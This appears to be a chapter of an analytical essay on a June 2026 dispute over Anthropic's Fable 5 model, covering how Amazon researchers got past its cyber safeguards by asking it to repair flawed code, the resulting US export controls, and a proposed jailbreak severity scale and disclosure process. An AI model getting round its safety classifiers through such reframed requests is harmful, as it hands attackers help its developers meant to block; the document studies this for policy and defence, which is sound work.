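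Stopping a training run is easier to reverse than releasing a model, so a demanding standard is less of a burden here than it would be for a product that millions of people use. But the developer has to pay for idle computers while the reviewers work. Six people took three months, working about one day a week, to review DeepMind's published case for a single model. If a developer needed approval every month, the reviewers would have to work much faster or approve arguments they had not finished checking.

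## The Fable 5 dispute of June 2026

Anthropic decided how to restrict Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI did the same for GPT-6 Astra, but in June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models. It did so after researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards on one of them, and Anthropic took both offline for everyone. Amazon was the attacker, Anthropic was the defender, and the administration had to judge Amazon's claim while also arguing in public that it was true.

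Three days after the order, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) warned that almost everything on the public record was second-hand and that much of it came from people with a stake in the dispute. Bloomberg published the order the next day, but many of the details still rest on unnamed sources from one side or the other.

### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing. It released Fable 5 to the public with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for dangerous help. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the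 company had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection. Anthropic treated the lack of objection as consent, as happened before the *Challenger* launch.

Amazon's researchers found that Fable 5 refused to look for security flaws in code but would reveal them when asked to repair the code. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026). On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about another subject, and they referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

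The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a call at 1 p.m. in which officials gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", without explaining the threat.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving access to either model to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone that night. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls this use of export controls unprecedented.

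Anthropic's engineers met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organisations (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block Amazon's technique. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

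Both sides argued about whether Amazon had "jailbroken" Fable 5, but they used the word to cover three different questions: whether anybody had bypassed a safeguard, whether the bypass helped attackers do something they could not already do, and whether it justified taking the model away from everyone.

### Was a safeguard bypassed?

Amazon had the burden of proof on this question and met it with a working example, in which Fable 5 refused one request but did much the same work in response to another. Anthropic accepts in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon had found a way to bypass the safeguards.

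Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and created the Pentagon's first bug bounty programme, disagreed. Anthropic privately gave her Amazon's report and asked for her opinion, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that Amazon's researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. She adds that they then needed several manual steps to turn the model's answers into scripts that tested the repairs. She says this is "not a guardrail bypass", because people who defend software need an AI that can fix bugs and check that the fixes work.

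She makes a good case for allowing such requests, but Anthropic had chosen to block some of them. It deliberately blocks many harmless requests as what it calls a safety margin around the dangerous ones. According to Anthropic, Amazon got into that margin, and the results involved only routine defensive work.

That description is generous, because Anthropic also says that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk tasks in its account of what Fable 5's classifiers should block. Whether a short program like this is a test or an exploit can depend on whether a defender or a criminal runs it, so it is hard to say which this one was.

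After an earlier claim by another researcher, an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak must get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities. By that definition, a developer can deny a jailbreak by showing that the answer was harmless, even if the safeguards were bypassed. *Redeploying Fable 5* has a better definition, which covers any technique that bypasses a model's safeguards and leaves harm to be discussed separately.

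The administration claimed much more than a narrow bypass. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, wrote that the jailbreak defeated the guardrails between the public model and Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* describes a workaround that opened "the full cyber abilities" of the stronger model. Unnamed sources in *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) said that the National Security Agency had reviewed the finding and believed Fable 5's guardrails could be stripped away.

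Amazon's results, as Anthropic and Moussouris describe them, show only that one kind of request got through. The administration should have carried the burden of showing that the rest of Mythos's abilities also became available, and it offered no public evidence of that.

### Did the bypass help attackers?

Anthropic's main defence was that attackers could get the same results without Fable 5. To show this, it tried Amazon's tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 were among those that found the same flaws. All eight models tested on the exploit could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models.

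As in the poison-gas dispute, it was reasonable to expect the defender to test the weaker models. Anthropic needed only one that matched Fable 5's results and found several, but it ran the tests itself and announced its findings without the models' answers.

Other experts supported its general point. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter saying that Anthropic's new models were good, but not uniquely good, at finding flaws and writing exploits. Moussouris also signed it but acknowledged that her colleagues had not read Amazon's report. The letter is therefore evidence about what other models can do, but adds little about what Amazon found.

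Anthropic's comparison shows that the results in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new, but it doesn't rule out that the technique could give them something new in other cases. The flaws in the report were easy enough for weaker models to find, so Fable 5 would have found them whether the technique unlocked all its hacking ability or only the routine part. The results are therefore almost no evidence for one possibility over the other.

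A better test would use the same technique on code with flaws that only a model as strong as Mythos can find. If Fable 5 repaired that code, an attacker could study the repairs to learn where the flaws were. Kahn points out that the model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. Anthropic says it does not want Fable 5 to reveal flaws that other widely available models cannot find. Its statement that Amazon's technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities" may well be true of harder code, but the tests it described do not establish this.

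Anthropic was also best placed to run the harder test, since it had both models and knew the most about which flaws only Mythos could find. Amazon had done enough by showing that the safeguard failed. It would be unreasonable to require every outside tester to work out how far a failure extends in someone else's model.

The administration used a different baseline. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the level Mythos had set. The official was comparing the models behind the safeguards, whereas Anthropic was comparing the answers that had got past them. The official's comparison was the right one if Amazon's technique could unlock the whole model, but Anthropic's was if the technique reached only the safety margin. The harder test would have done much to settle which was right.

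### Did it justify withdrawal?

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people over a narrow potential jailbreak. It said that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases by the leading developers. Before launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

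Anthropic is right that no developer could meet a standard that forbids every bypass. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* makes the same point, and *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that researchers have found even universal jailbreaks in some of the most advanced models. But it is unclear whether the administration was applying such a standard, because Lutnick did not explain in his letter why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's reporting in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026).

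Officials gave their reasons elsewhere, and many concerned Anthropic's behaviour. Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior official who told Politico that export controls were "a last resort" after hours of begging the company to cooperate. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything and had received no details. According to Politico's account, as summarised in Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, Amodei joined three calls that day and argued that officials had misunderstood the problem.

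If Amodei did refuse, that would help explain why officials did not choose a milder remedy. It would not make the bypass any more dangerous, since a company might also refuse when the alarm is false. According to Politico, officials also felt they had "proof" that Amazon's findings were enough to raise national security concerns. Evidence that raises a concern roughly meets the burden of production and justifies an investigation, but a withdrawal that affects so many people needs stronger evidence.

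In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department's under secretary for export controls, gave a House committee a different reason. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When a member asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said such assessments were the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic says that CAISI researchers tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The two statements are compatible, because an official could consider the safeguards strong and still think the model too dangerous to release.

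The administration may also have had a reason unrelated to Amazon's report. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* describes fears that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Only one source supports this explanation, and Anthropic says officials did not raise it when they discussed the jailbreak. If this was the real reason, a better classifier on Fable 5 would not have addressed the concern.

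Lutnick's letter put the burden of persuasion on Anthropic, because the restrictions would last until the government granted a licence or changed its mind. A reactor company carries the same burden, but its opponents must first give a specific objection and the basis for it, and Lutnick gave neither. Kessler said this kind of letter does not need approval from the other departments that review licence applications.

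Anthropic complained on the day of the order that the government had given it only "verbal evidence". It had already reviewed a written report that it believed was the basis for the order. That weakens the complaint, but Anthropic still had to guess which claim to answer and what evidence would be enough.

The legal basis was also doubtful. Lutnick cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including China and Russia, but restricted access for foreign nationals from every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether a company exports a model by letting a foreigner send the model a question and read the answer. A legal technology company sued the government over the order on 23 June.

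The administration's best argument was that it had to act quickly. An attacker might use a serious bypass within hours, so a suspension of a day or two can be reasonable on weak evidence while somebody checks it. The blog post *The Once And Future Fable #3* takes roughly this view. It argues that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when the government asked, and that the government deserves some deference in a declared emergency, but that people must then examine its claims. The post examines them with the help of Moussouris's review and concludes that there was no jailbreak.

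This argument grew weaker the longer the suspension lasted. Once officials had the report and Anthropic's engineers were in Washington, the officials could have compared Fable 5's answers with those of other public models. But Fable 5 stayed offline for more than two weeks after the first meeting at the Commerce Department. Companies that were using the models to find and fix their own flaws also lost access.

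The repair raises another doubt about the order. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, and that the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. It admits that the classifier also interrupts more harmless programming work. Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse for defenders, and the repair did make it worse for them.

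If one attempt in 100 still succeeds and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Blocking 99 per cent of attempts would therefore be a poor reason to lift the controls if the technique gave access to Mythos's full abilities. If it gave access only to routine work, the government had little reason to impose the controls. The decision to lift them makes more sense if officials had come to accept at least part of Anthropic's argument about the baseline.

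### The missing evidence

Nobody outside the dispute could check the main claims, because Amazon's report stayed private while the models were offline. Moussouris's review is the best independent account of the report, but Anthropic chose her. According to Kahn, an unnamed source complained that the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat". Her politics are irrelevant to what the researchers asked the model to do. It would have been better to let several other experts read the report, including some the government trusted.

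The administration's own evaluation was no easier to examine. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the technical tests behind his decision and the "evidentiary thresholds" he had applied (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether other public models had the same ability, and whether the department had judged them all by the same standard. The department could have answered most of these questions quickly if it had settled its standard before the dispute.

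### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Soon after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking. It had worked on the draft with partners in Project Glasswing, and named Amazon, Microsoft and Google as partners in the effort to agree on a common standard. On 28 November 2026, Anthropic's page still described the scale as an early draft.

The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (none) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. To find the level, a scorer rates the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the results:

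| Axis | What the scorer asks | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Public tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many kinds of target or attack does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many different targets and attacks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work turns the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt that works on the first or second try |
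| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker learn the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level. People may use their judgement to raise that level but never to lower it. They might raise it because the model has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, or because nobody can fix the problem soon.

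Anthropic illustrates the first rule with Log4Shell, a real flaw in very widely used software. If somebody had jailbroken an AI model in December 2021 and got it to find Log4Shell before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak serious. If somebody jailbreaks a model today and it finds the same flaw, the gain over the baseline is zero, because the flaw is now famous and every scanner detects it.

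It makes sense to measure a jailbreak against what attackers have now, but the first rule gives a lot of power to whoever chooses the baseline and runs the comparison. By Anthropic's account of the evidence, Amazon's finding would probably have scored zero for capability gain and been rated CJS-0, so Anthropic was proposing a rule that would probably have settled its recent dispute in its own favor.

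That does not make the rule wrong, since a bypass that gives attackers nothing is a bad reason to recall a model. But a scorer might rate only the answers in the report. Amazon's researchers tried their technique on easy code. If the scorer gives those answers a zero, nobody has to rate the technique's breadth or find out whether it also works on difficult code. The scorer should rate capability gain by the hardest task on which the technique works, so somebody has to look for that task before the scorer gives a zero.

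The second rule stops a company from calculating a high score and then arguing for a lower one, but a company can still get a low score earlier by taking a generous view of what other tools can do. The draft also leaves unclear whether people may use judgement to raise a score after a zero has stopped the process.

A baseline that includes rival models can also let every company excuse its own safeguard failures. If one company releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks that unlock the same abilities in other companies' models will score zero, and each company can truthfully say that its own failure adds nothing to what attackers can already do. Anthropic avoided part of this problem in June by pointing out that other models found the flaws without any jailbreak, so attackers did not need to defeat anyone's safeguards to get that help.

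### Who should grade a jailbreak?

Rich Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks to AI companies, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. In August 2026 they welcomed the severity scale but objected that developers still grade reports about their own products. Companies like to advertise that their safeguards have survived outside attacks, so they have a reason to call a successful attack minor. They may also fear that a written record of the problem would help someone sue them.

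Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute how severe they are and set their own timetable for fixing them. Developers may not listen to other researchers at all. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including partly redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google, Meta and xAI's successor, SpaceXAI, exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

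OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports about chemical and biological weapons, but researchers must first sign agreements not to discuss what they find, and they cannot see the criteria for grading their reports. Anthropic's newer programme for hacking jailbreaks in Fable 5 does not pay, but it is more open. Anyone can submit a report without signing such an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish the finding after agreeing the timing with Anthropic.

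Barton-Cooper and Gleave want every developer to publish its grading criteria and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval, and would have to count each case in published statistics. This would leave the developer with the final decision but discourage it from repeatedly dismissing good reports.

They propose later handing the grading to an independent clearinghouse, which would tell all the affected companies and the relevant parts of government about a jailbreak at the same time, give the companies a limited period to fix it, and then help the researcher publish it. Their model is the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models into that centre's existing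 process.

Both work in jailbreak research and could benefit from a better-funded reporting system, and their evidence about how companies treat reports comes largely from their own experience. But the conflict of interest they describe exists even in a company that behaves well. In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic ran the comparison with weaker models, chose the outside reviewer and then helped write the scale. The government was no more neutral, because it would have had to admit a mistake if the bypass turned out to be harmless.

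A clearinghouse would have its own conflict of interest, because the companies would pay the rewards and help write the criteria. It would also need enough access to each model to test a jailbreak on tasks that weaker models cannot do. Otherwise it would have to rely on the developer's comparison. It would also have to work fast. A grader that took three days would have missed the 90-minute deadline on 12 June, but it would have had an answer before Anthropic's engineers finished their first day of meetings in Washington.
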